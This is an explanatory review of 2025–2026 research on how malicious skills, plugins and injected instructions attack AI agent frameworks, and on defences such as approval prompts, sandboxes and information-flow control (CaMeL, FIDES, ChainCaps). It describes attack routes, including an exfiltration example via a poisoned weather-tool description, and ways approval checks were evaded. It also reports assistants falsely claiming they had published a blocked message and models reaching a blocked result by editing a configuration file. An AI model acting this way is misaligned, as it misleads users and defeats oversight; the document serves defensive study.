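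A policy protects the user only if the framework checks every relevant action against it. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for unchecked actions in 11 open-source assistants. All 11 ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the choice of model can't explain differences between them.

The researchers' program, TrustProbe, first searches an assistant's code for routes by which text from a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. It found 1,566 such routes. For each route, a language model writes a plausible skill that contains a unique marker. TrustProbe installs the skill, runs the assistant and records whether the marker reaches the operation by that route. If it doesn't, TrustProbe revises the skill and may try again. The researchers counted a vulnerability only if they also saw the harm happen, for example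 when a test file's contents appeared in the conversation.

Researchers verified 104 vulnerabilities. Of these, 49 let a skill run any command its author chose, 27 exposed files, 22 allowed changes to files, five allowed network requests and one allowed injected code to run. The tests used permissive settings, with approval prompts turned off in assistants that had them. None of the assistants had a sandbox on by default, though DB-GPT isolated the code it ran.

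The researchers then repeated the attacks by pasting each skill's text into an ordinary user message, with no skill installed. They also reinstalled the skills and ran the attacks under the strictest approval settings that worked without a person present.

| Assistant | Vulnerabilities through skills | Reproduced as a prompt | Exploitable under strict approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 1 | 22 |
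| OpenCode | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Pochi | 13 | 9 | No approval settings |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Cline | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DB-GPT | 1 | 0 | No approval settings |
| Agent Zero | 1 | 1 | No approval settings |
| Total | 104 | 33 | 31 of 89 |

The researchers counted routes through the code that an attacker could use. An attacker needs only one, so OpenClaw's 24 vulnerabilities don't make it 24 times as dangerous as Agent Zero.

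Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked when pasted into the user's message, although a user's message normally carries more authority than a skill. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the model usually took a different route or used different inputs, and rarely refused the pasted text. They attribute this to how frameworks present skills. OpenClaw, for example, lists installed skills under a heading marked as mandatory and tells the model to read and follow any that match the task, while pasted text comes with no such heading or instruction.

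The drop from 104 to 33 probably exaggerates this effect. TrustProbe had selected and revised the attacks until they worked as skills, and the comparison used those original successes instead of fresh runs. Because a model doesn't behave identically on every run, some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt as skills too.

Eight assistants had approval settings, which applied to 89 of the vulnerabilities. Under the strict settings, the framework rejected any request for approval or left it waiting. Even so, 31 attacks (34.8%) worked, so a user who refused every request would not have stopped them. OpenClaw accounted for 22 of the 31. In the other seven assistants, 9 of 65 attacks (14%) worked.

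Nine of the 31 attacks succeeded because the framework never checked a policy that covered them. Kimi Code CLI accepted the user's rules against certain tools but did not load them at startup. OpenClaw checked its command settings on two routes but not on the default local one.

In the other 22 cases, the policy did not cover the operation. OpenClaw's approval settings governed commands but not its tools for reading and writing files, which explains 19 cases. A permission extension for Pi blocked writing and editing but allowed reading, and the weather attack starts by reading the private file. The extension's designers presumably considered reading harmless because it changes nothing. In Hermes and Qwen Code, the policy blocked the obvious tool, but a search function started another program without an approval prompt.

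According to the logs, the framework blocked 40 of the 58 attacks that failed under strict settings. The other 18 didn't happen again, so the approval settings may not be why they failed.

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) examined 470 security advisories about OpenClaw in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*. Seventy-seven concerned its rules for commands. OpenClaw tried to work out what a command would do from its text, but the same program can often run under a different name or with abbreviated options. Another 39 concerned its sandbox, whose strength depended on how the user had configured the underlying container software. A check made when an operation happens, such as when a file is opened, is harder to bypass because it runs however the operation was requested.

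### When a skill's text may reach a sensitive operation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when a framework has trusted a skill too much. Text from a skill may reach a sensitive operation only if at least one of these is true:

- The framework has validated the text for that operation.
- The user has consented to that kind of use.
- The framework still knows, at the enforcement point, that the text came from the skill.

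If the weather plugin were a skill, its attack would break the rule. The framework hasn't checked whether the private file's path is suitable, the user hasn't agreed to let the skill choose files, and the file-reading tool receives a path with no record of where it came from. When a tool ran, none of the 11 assistants could determine whether its inputs came from a skill or from the user.

Knowing the source protects users only if the framework uses that knowledge well. OpenClaw has a setting that makes it automatically trust programs included in an installed skill and run them without asking the user. Qwen Code reads a list of tools from the skill itself and approves them for the session, so the skill's author decides which tools are approved. A declaration made at installation should set an upper limit on what a skill can do, and the user or a trusted reviewer should decide how much of that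 to grant.

Frameworks can't solve the problem by closing the vulnerable routes, because ordinary skills use them. The researchers tested 633 real skills in 2,963 runs, and 743 runs (25.1%) used one of these routes. Using one doesn't make a skill malicious, but the researchers turned 15 of these cases into working attacks with small edits, usually to a web address.

### Why users approve harmful actions

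In the weather attack, an approval prompt would ask whether the assistant may read a certain file. The tool belongs to an honest server, and the user has probably approved it many times. The prompt would not show that the idea came from the weather plugin. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. It also cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

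Approval prompts often don't explain even the action itself. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

That study examined 290 reports of assistants damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the assistant had approved its own actions automatically, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. Most of these reports weren't about attacks, but an attacker benefits from the same habits.

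A long record of approvals is also poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. A framework that learned from those approvals could give a plugin more access because the user was tired. The study also notes that assistants look for another way to reach their goal after a refusal. This helps if the user objected to the method, but a user who objected to the goal may soon have to refuse it again in a different form.

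Products have tried to reduce the number of permission prompts. Users can permanently approve a type of action, but this gradually widens the set of actions a malicious plugin can use. They can also approve a whole plan at once, but the plan may omit the file or address that makes it dangerous. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial assistants' only alternative to asking the user is often to let a language model decide, and that users may have little or no control over that model. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. It saves the user effort, but an attacker may be able to fool the reviewing model too.

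A better prompt would show the weather user which private file was requested, that the request followed an instruction in the weather plugin's description, and that the question about New York can be answered without the file. Most people would refuse that request. To write this prompt, the framework would need information about where the instruction came from, which the assistants in the TrustProbe study lacked.

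### Task rules in OpenClaw

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar defence to OpenClaw and tests it against malicious skills and tools. Before the assistant calls any tool, the model uses the user's request to derive rules about which commands, files and internet addresses the task needs. The user can correct these rules, but fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, take priority. If no rule covers an action, ClawGuard asks the user. A language model also judges each skill before its first use, and ClawGuard removes recognisable secrets from tool inputs and results.

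The table shows the attack success rate on three benchmarks, with and without ClawGuard. Skill-Inject tests skills, MCPTox tests tool descriptions, and MCPSecurityBench tests several kinds of attack by MCP servers.

| Model in OpenClaw | Skill-Inject | MCPTox | MCPSecurityBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% → 13.1% | 66.4% → 16.4% | 68.9% → 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.3% → 10.7% | 39.5% → 13.0% | 17.1% → 9.3% |
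| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.5% → 11.9% | 38.1% → 10.3% | 30.4% → 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.8% → 6.0% | 35.6% → 12.8% | 0.7% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% → 0% | 9.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

ClawGuard helped every model that had room to improve, but the choice of model mattered at least as much. On Skill-Inject and MCPTox, Sonnet 4.6 with no added defence resisted attacks better than any other model did with ClawGuard. The model also affects how well the defence works, because it writes the task rules and judges the skills. In tests on real skills that scanners had flagged as suspicious, most of the remaining failures involved weaker models, which sometimes mistook harmful behaviour for part of the task.

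The researchers refused every approval request in these attack tests, so the comparable utility figure comes from tests that also allowed no approvals. In those tests, OpenClaw kept 87.4% of its normal performance on web, operating-system and coding tasks. It kept 95.1% with up to three approvals per task, but those runs contained no attacks. The results therefore don't show how well ClawGuard works when a tired user approves three requests and one of them is malicious.

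Some attacks on Skill-Inject succeeded without any suspicious call. One skill told the assistant to give websites about green energy a high score without reviewing them, and another told it to delete paragraphs containing certain political terms from a document. The assistant had permission to score websites and edit documents, so rules about files and addresses did not block these actions. Zhao, Li and colleagues list six such cases and describe them as common to all five models, but their reported rates imply five failures for GPT-5.4 and none for Sonnet 4.6.

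### Rules fitted to known attacks

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working test accounts for e-mail and chat, and a wallet holding a small amount of cryptocurrency. The 169 attacks arrived in group chats, e-mails, local documents, web tutorials and code repositories. The attack success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

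Every group-chat attack worked against all five models. The researchers traced this to OpenClaw's code, which gave messages from anyone in the group the same role as messages from the assistant's owner, so a better model probably wouldn't fix the problem.

They then added two layers of defence. The first searches incoming text for suspicious patterns before the model reads it. The second checks each tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. The attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero with GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested this way. The defence interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls on 123 ordinary tasks.

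This is weaker evidence of general protection than it may seem. The attacks had five goals, including stealing wallet files, disabling the firewall and forwarding private e-mail. The researchers wrote seven custom rules for this test, covering wallets, firewalls and e-mail, among other things. They also counted an attack as stopped when the defence sent it for review, although a user could then have approved it. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban state that they fitted the policy to the benchmark and don't claim it would protect users in general. None of the attacks used a tool description or an installed skill.

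The result shows that specific rules can protect specific things with few interruptions. A user with a cryptocurrency wallet could reasonably require review of every transfer, whatever the assistant has read. But interruptions were rare partly because many of the ordinary tasks used tools that the custom rules didn't cover.

### When one control undoes another

Singh and Srinivasa studied what happens when a framework combines controls. In their example, a coding assistant has to upload a status report to an approved service, and a planted instruction tells it to include a secret. They used three components:

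- A guard checks each call that the model proposes, including whether it goes to an approved address.
- A sandbox gives the assistant's tools no network access.
- A mediator outside the sandbox sends the requests that the guard has approved.

A pilot and a larger set of tasks that followed both used a Gemma model on a local computer. Harm could mean a leaked secret, contact with an unapproved service or a change to a protected file.

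| Controls | Harmful runs, pilot | Harmful runs, larger set | Ordinary tasks completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a search for secrets | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all the harm, but it also blocked every upload the user wanted. Adding the mediator restored the uploads but let secrets out again, because the guard had approved the address without considering what the request contained, and the mediator sent the request from outside the sandbox. The three controls together therefore gave less protection than the sandbox alone, though a user might expect more.

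These figures come from one model, and each task ran only twice, so they show that such attacks can succeed but are poor estimates of how often. An attack that encoded the secret also succeeded in both runs when the researchers combined two existing security products, the guard SafeAgents and the sandbox OpenShell, with their own mediator.

Searching each request for secrets helped only when the request contained a complete line from the secret file. In the larger set, the model twice sent the secret value without the name that preceded it on its line, and the search missed it both times. The search also missed encoded secrets.

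Singh and Srinivasa then listed the exact messages that the mediator could send. This blocked both attacks, but also both legitimate uploads, because the assistant had written a line break in a different form from the one on the list. Accepting several forms of line break let both uploads through and still blocked both attacks. After each of the four refusals in the stricter test, the assistant claimed that it had published the message. A framework should therefore tell the user directly when it blocks an action, rather than rely on the model to report it.

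The guard's record could also be misleading. The guard asked a language model to judge a call 18 times, and 12 of those judgements failed because the model ran out of space for its answer. Each time, the guard blocked the call, which is the safe choice, but someone counting blocks would have credited the model with recognising attacks it hadn't finished assessing.

A list of permitted messages works for a fixed status notice, but nobody can list in advance every report an assistant might write from a user's files. To protect secrets in those files, the framework would need rules that track them from the call that reads them to the call that would send them.

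## Tracking plugin data through to the action it influences

Information-flow control tracks plugin data through to the action it influences. The framework gives every value a label, updates the labels whenever the assistant combines values, and checks them at the enforcement point before each action. A model can ignore a source label in its context, but ordinary code applies these labels even when an attacker has fooled the model. The idea long predates language models, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds on an information-flow model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976.

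### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels with two parts. Integrity records whether a value comes from a trusted source, and confidentiality records who may read it. The user's request is trusted. A web page and an e-mail from a stranger are both untrusted, but anyone may read the web page, while only the sender and recipients may read the e-mail.

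When the assistant derives a new value from two others, the new value is only as trustworthy as the less trusted of the two, and only people who may read both may read the result. If i is the integrity of a value, with trusted ranked below untrusted, and R is the set of its permitted readers, the rule is

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (max(i₁, i₂), R₁ ∩ R₂)

where ⊔ stands for combining two labels. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cleo may read a trusted sales report, and that Ben, Cleo and Dan may read an untrusted e-mail. A summary of both is untrusted, and only Ben and Cleo may read it.

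The rule also applies to the model's output. Because the framework can't determine which part of the context led to a particular sentence, it takes the cautious approach of giving the output the combined labels of everything in the context.

Costa and colleagues then need only two basic policies:

- The framework allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and the inputs are trusted.
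- It allows a call that sends data out only if everyone who would receive the data may read it.

If the framework enforced only the first policy, it would send a private file to anyone the user named, on the assumption that the user meant it. With only the second, an attacker could still make the assistant send an e-mail, but only to people entitled to its contents.

### The weather plugin, twice

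Suppose the weather plugin's description is accurate this time, but its forecast contains an instruction to e-mail the user's travel plans to an outside address. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser version of the first policy for messages, and the framework uses it for e-mail. The decision to send and the recipient must be trusted, but the body may contain untrusted text.

| | The forecast tries to trigger an e-mail | The user has asked for an e-mail |
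|---|---|---|
| Request | "What's the weather in New York?" | "Email Sam the New York forecast." |
| Label of the forecast | Untrusted, anyone may read it | Untrusted, anyone may read it |
| Decision to send | Untrusted, because the model had read the forecast | Trusted, because it rests on the request alone |
| Recipient | Untrusted, from the forecast | Trusted, from the request |
| Body | The travel plans, which only the user may read | The forecast, which Sam may read |
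| Result | The framework blocks the e-mail | The framework sends the e-mail |

In the first case, the model reads the forecast to answer the question, and everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, including its request to send mail. The framework blocks the e-mail without having to recognise the sentence as an attack.

In the second case, the model requests the forecast and the e-mail without reading the forecast, and the framework inserts the forecast text into the e-mail body. The text remains untrusted. Sam receives the malicious sentence along with the weather, and if Sam also has an assistant, that assistant should label the message as untrusted again.

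If the model had read the forecast before deciding to send it, the framework would have blocked the e-mail the user wanted. To be useful, an assistant that uses these labels has to plan as much as possible without reading what its plugins return.

### Planning without reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six ways to build assistants that resist prompt injection. All six follow the principle that once an assistant has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with consequences.

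In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it sees any results. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then e-mail the boss. Text in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the content of the e-mail.

In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model refers to the results by variable name and never sees their contents. A simple variant suits large collections of documents. To find this month's invoices, for example, the assistant gives each file to a separate quarantined model that can answer only yes or no, so a malicious file can at worst be mistaken for an invoice.

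In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program that calls the tools and the quarantined model. CaMeL is the best-known example.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, at Google DeepMind in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

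1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable, with labels for its sources and permitted readers.
3. Where the program needs someone to understand a text, for example to find an address in an e-mail, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as another labelled variable.
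4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that looks at the inputs and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

For the e-mail to Sam, the program might be:

```
forecast = get_weather("New York")
note = quarantined_model("Write a short note from this forecast", forecast)
send_email(to="Sam", body=note)
```

The program is written before the forecast arrives, so the forecast can't add a fourth line, but it can still change the note because the quarantined model may follow the malicious sentence. The policies are meant to limit this kind of manipulation. For instance, a policy could block the e-mail if the program had taken the recipient's address from a web page.

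### What CaMeL costs

According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its original evaluation, compared with 84% for the undefended system. A seven-point loss is modest for a system that provides a guarantee, but later tests found a larger loss.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies switched off and then on. The last column counts only completed attack runs, because some did not finish.

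| Policies | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks. Adding the policies stopped the last few but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. TypeGuard, a different system, had a similar drop on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, completing 15 of 21 without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers think many of these tasks need data flows that no secure policy would allow. If so, a better implementation still couldn't complete them.

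The policies' benefits look small relative to their drawbacks here partly because of the attacks. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so a fixed plan is enough to stop it. Policies matter more when an attacker falsifies data instead of giving instructions, as in the agent data injection that Choi and colleagues tested.

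A fixed plan can also be flexible enough to let an attacker choose which tools it calls. One banking task asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that interpreted the instructions one by one, with a case for each tool, so an attacker who could write to the file could call any tool. This caused two of the five attacks that succeeded with policies off.

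Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without data policies on a benchmark in which one assistant delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss would probably be larger with data policies switched on.

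### FIDES and the price of reading

CaMeL's plan can branch on what a tool returns, but only in ways the program already provides for. That isn't enough for a request like "do the tasks on my to-do list", which doesn't specify which tools the assistant will need.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model requests one tool call at a time. When a result arrives, the framework hides only the parts that would make the context less trusted, so the model might see an e-mail's date but find a variable in place of its body. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread or have a quarantined model process it. It can also open the variable, but then the whole context becomes untrusted and the framework blocks most later actions.

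A middle course is to let the main model read only a very small answer drawn from the untrusted data. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of three recent e-mails asks for a meeting. The main model has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads only that answer. If it is yes, a second query extracts the details, which go to the calendar tool without the main model seeing them. An attacker can still cause a false calendar entry, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to do something else. FIDES records each value's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free-form text.

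Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without restricting answers to fixed types. The attack counts leave out cases that, in their judgment, the benchmark scored wrongly. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Assistant | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
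| Ordinary, with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

When the ordinary assistant with policies reads one untrusted Slack message, the untrusted label spreads to its context, and the framework then refuses most of what the user wanted. Hiding text in variables makes some of those tasks possible again, except in travel, where the policies already allowed many actions and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES's completion rate was 8 points higher than that of the ordinary assistant with policies, but about 34 points lower than that of the one without. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary assistant with policies grew to 16 points.

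The zero in the attack column depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. Someone labelling a real mailbox has no list of the attacks to expect, and an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted would get past the policies.

More precise tracking could reduce label spread. Costa and colleagues mention work that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer, so that the answer needs only those messages' labels. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes newer, similar systems, including Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive inputs of a call.

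### Counting approvals instead of failures

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like the one above are unfair to information-flow control. An undefended assistant finishes more tasks because nothing stops it, but in practice its users would have to approve every consequential action. Information-flow labels identify the actions that don't need approval.

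They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an assistant could finish without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary assistant that asks before every action with consequences finished 24.3%. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but gives the model the policies so it can plan around them.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. This saves work, but a user who overlooks an eleventh job hidden in the e-mail approves that too. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that a program would have requested and assumed that people would stop every attack. They did not test whether real users, who are less reliable, read a long e-mail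 carefully before endorsing it.

### Permissions that can only shrink

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each value a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. A label such as "untrusted" or "secret" doesn't specify those destinations. In the paper's example, an assistant reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches public pay data from the web, summarises both and e-mails the summary to a mailing list. A policy that checks each call separately could allow every step, even though together the steps send salary data outside the company.

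If tool t produces a value y from inputs x₁ to xₖ, the budget of y is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the most that any output of this tool may do. An intersection can remove destinations but never add one, so a value can't gain permissions by passing through more tools. If the framework may show the salaries only to the user, the same goes for the summary, even though the pay data in it could go anywhere. Before each call that sends or changes something, the framework checks that the destination is in the budget of every value that contributed to the call. An exception requires a signed token that works once.

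ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the assistant and its MCP servers, so neither has to change. Jiang and colleagues tested it with five models on 56 attacks and 26 legitimate tasks. ChainCaps cut the attack success rate from 25.2–67.8%, depending on the model, to at most 4.8%, and the assistants still completed 96% to 100% of the legitimate tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded moved data in ways the proxy couldn't monitor, for example by writing a script that ran later.

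Label spread also affects budgets. The proxy has no access to which part of the context the model used, so it keeps one budget for the whole context. It wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult legitimate tasks, and 20% when each task started with a fresh budget.

*AgentCap* (2026) applies the shrinking rule to assistants that delegate work. An assistant receives a signed permission limited to particular actions, resources and a period of time. It can pass on part of that permission, but never more than it holds. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, another benchmark for injected instructions.

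### The work of writing policies

Someone has to write down, for each tool, where its data comes from and where its output may go. Jiang and colleagues compared three versions of these manifests:

| Who or what guided the manifest | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 100% |
| Checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Neither | 27.3% | 50% |

A careless manifest is worse on both counts, letting most attacks through and blocking half of the legitimate work. Jiang and colleagues conclude that writing good manifests is the main obstacle to using ChainCaps, ahead of speed or compatibility. The checklist result is encouraging because a marketplace or an employer could have people without deep expertise write most manifests. A plugin's author knows the tool best but is a risky choice to write its manifest, because a malicious author could declare a generous budget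 and ChainCaps would enforce it.

CaMeL also needs documentation of each tool's return format, because its privileged model writes the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add return formats to every tool description in both of their benchmarks. They regard this as a modest task, done once per set of tools, but for third-party plugins somebody would have to repeat it whenever the format changed.

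CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, makes policies more useful by checking CaMeL's program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of all possible paths and tests rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the model gets a description of that path and can repair its plan before any tool runs. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the forbidden step.

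### Gaps in the tracking

Labels protect only against the data flows that the framework tracks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could treat an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer string. They also found that code the program skips can leak information. For example, a program might set a variable `rich` to true, then change it to false unless the user's bank balance exceeds a limit. If the balance exceeds the limit, the program skips the change, and CaMeL doesn't mark `rich` as secret. If a later step sends an email only when `rich` is true, the email reveals to the recipient that the balance exceeds the limit.

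To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for assistants and gave a computer-checked proof that its label tracking has no leaks of this kind. Using GPT-5.2 and with its checks always on, their assistant, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. It does better partly because its planner may endorse certain untrusted data, such as payment details in a file the user named. The planner decides this before reading the file, but every endorsement gives up some protection.

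The gap is larger when one assistant delegates to another. Peters-Gill et al. ran three assistants, each protected by its own instance of CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email a copy to an outside address. The coordinating assistant correctly handled the database text as a variable without reading it, but then inserted the text into its message to the notification assistant. The notification assistant treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner added a step to send the email. He et al. found the same confusion in coding assistants that delegate work.

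The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter rejects any instruction to another assistant that contains tool output, which must be sent as a labelled variable instead. On a version of AgentDojo for several assistants, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each assistant, and never with multi-CaMeL. The undefended rate varied widely between models and was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. Compared with separate CaMeLs, multi-CaMeL lowered utility on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

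### False content in an allowed action

Two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded against Randori, both in the same way. The user had asked the assistant to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The assistant followed the user's instruction, using the file the user had named. Garby and colleagues note that the same failure occurred in CaMeL's original evaluation and consider it a general limit of information-flow control. The framework could block the payment only by refusing to act on any file, which would also stop the user from paying legitimate bills this way.

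The e-mail to Sam has the same weakness. If the weather service reports sunshine when a storm is coming, Sam gets a false forecast even though every label is correct. The framework can still use the labels to identify which actions depend on the plugin's data. A user could accept that risk for an e-mail about the weather, but require a second source or an approval before the assistant cancels a flight because of the forecast.

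### Descriptions that enter before the plan

The original weather attack hides its instruction in the tool's description, which the planner reads before it writes a plan. FIDES and CaMeL both treat descriptions as trusted, and Kolluri and colleagues state that tool poisoning is outside the scope of these systems and of their own system. The results above therefore don't show how well any of the three would resist such an attack.

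If the planner obeyed the extra sentence, its plan would read the private file, post the contents to the attacker's address and then fetch the forecast. Under the definitions, the policy on trusted decisions would allow every step, because the plan rests only on supposedly trusted text. A strict policy on readers would block the post, because only the user may read the file. But PRUDENTIA would allow it, because it permits a call that sends data out if either policy is satisfied. CaMeL would also allow it if run without data policies, as Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it.

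Labelling the description as untrusted isn't enough, because the planner has to read it to learn how the tool works. The planner's context would then be untrusted from the start, and the framework would block every action that requires a trusted decision. CaMeL also needs return formats, which makes the problem worse because plugin authors have to supply more of the text that the planner trusts.

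A quarantined model can inspect the descriptions first, as in the browser defence by Lee and colleagues, though an attacker who knew the model's instructions usually got past it. Tool names need the same inspection. The two attacks through returned content that beat this defence used a malicious name to prompt the assistant to call the tool before the inspection had finished. Lee and colleagues propose holding back all calls until the quarantined model has checked everything about a tool that the planner can see. A check on the finished plan, like CaMeLoT's, could add protection that doesn't depend on recognising malicious wording. A rule against posting to the web after reading a private file would reject the corrupted weather plan before the assistant had opened anything.

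## What a low attack success rate does and does not show

FIDES and multi-CaMeL both reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero in their developers' tests. But GPT-5.5 also had an ASR of zero in the multi-CaMeL test without any defence. A user can't tell from a low rate whether the framework caused it, or how long the protection would last against a more determined attacker.

### Four outcomes behind one number

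An attack can fail because the model refuses or because the framework blocks a call, and the ASR does not distinguish between the two. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separates them by recording everything that passes between the framework and the model. Han's *Weighing the Envelope* applies the scheme to malicious plugins. The table shows what each outcome would look like in the weather attack and how often it occurred in Han's main experiment.

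| Outcome | In the weather attack | Share of Han's 900 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model disregards the extra sentence and gives the forecast | 50.1% |
| Partly misled | The model reads the private file, then stops of its own accord | 13.8% |
| Blocked | The model tries to post the file, and the framework refuses | 9.1% |
| Success | The attacker receives the file | 27.0% |

The 900 runs used a different attack, in which another assistant asked the target to install a program that would later send files out. Han tried three versions of it on Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with five Chinese models. The attack failed in 73% of runs, but the frameworks blocked it in only about one in eight of those runs.

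Separating the four outcomes also makes the differences between frameworks easier to understand. The models refused less often in OpenClaw (35% of runs) than in Claude Code (46%), yet the attack succeeded in only 24% of OpenClaw's runs, compared with 45% of Claude Code's. In the other 41% of OpenClaw's runs, the model stopped partway or the framework blocked it. In one version of the attack, the model kimi-k2.7-code never refused in OpenClaw, but the attack never succeeded. The same attack on the same model succeeded every time in Claude Code. Han credits OpenClaw's own blocking for this, which is a much better reason to praise a framework than a low overall success rate.

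The framework can also contribute to a refusal. The same five models refused most often in Hermes (69%), and Han traced this to a warning Hermes adds to messages from other assistants that the sender is untrusted. With one model, an attack that had never succeeded in Hermes worked in 60% of 20 runs after Han replaced the warning with neutral wording. The four outcomes show where an attack stopped, but researchers have to switch a mechanism off to find out whether it helped stop the attack.

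Another weakness of the refusal category is that it includes runs in which the assistant did only the harmless part of the task, so a model that overlooked the malicious instruction could count as having refused it. Blocks can also be temporary, since the model sometimes got the same result by editing a configuration file after OpenClaw blocked a command.

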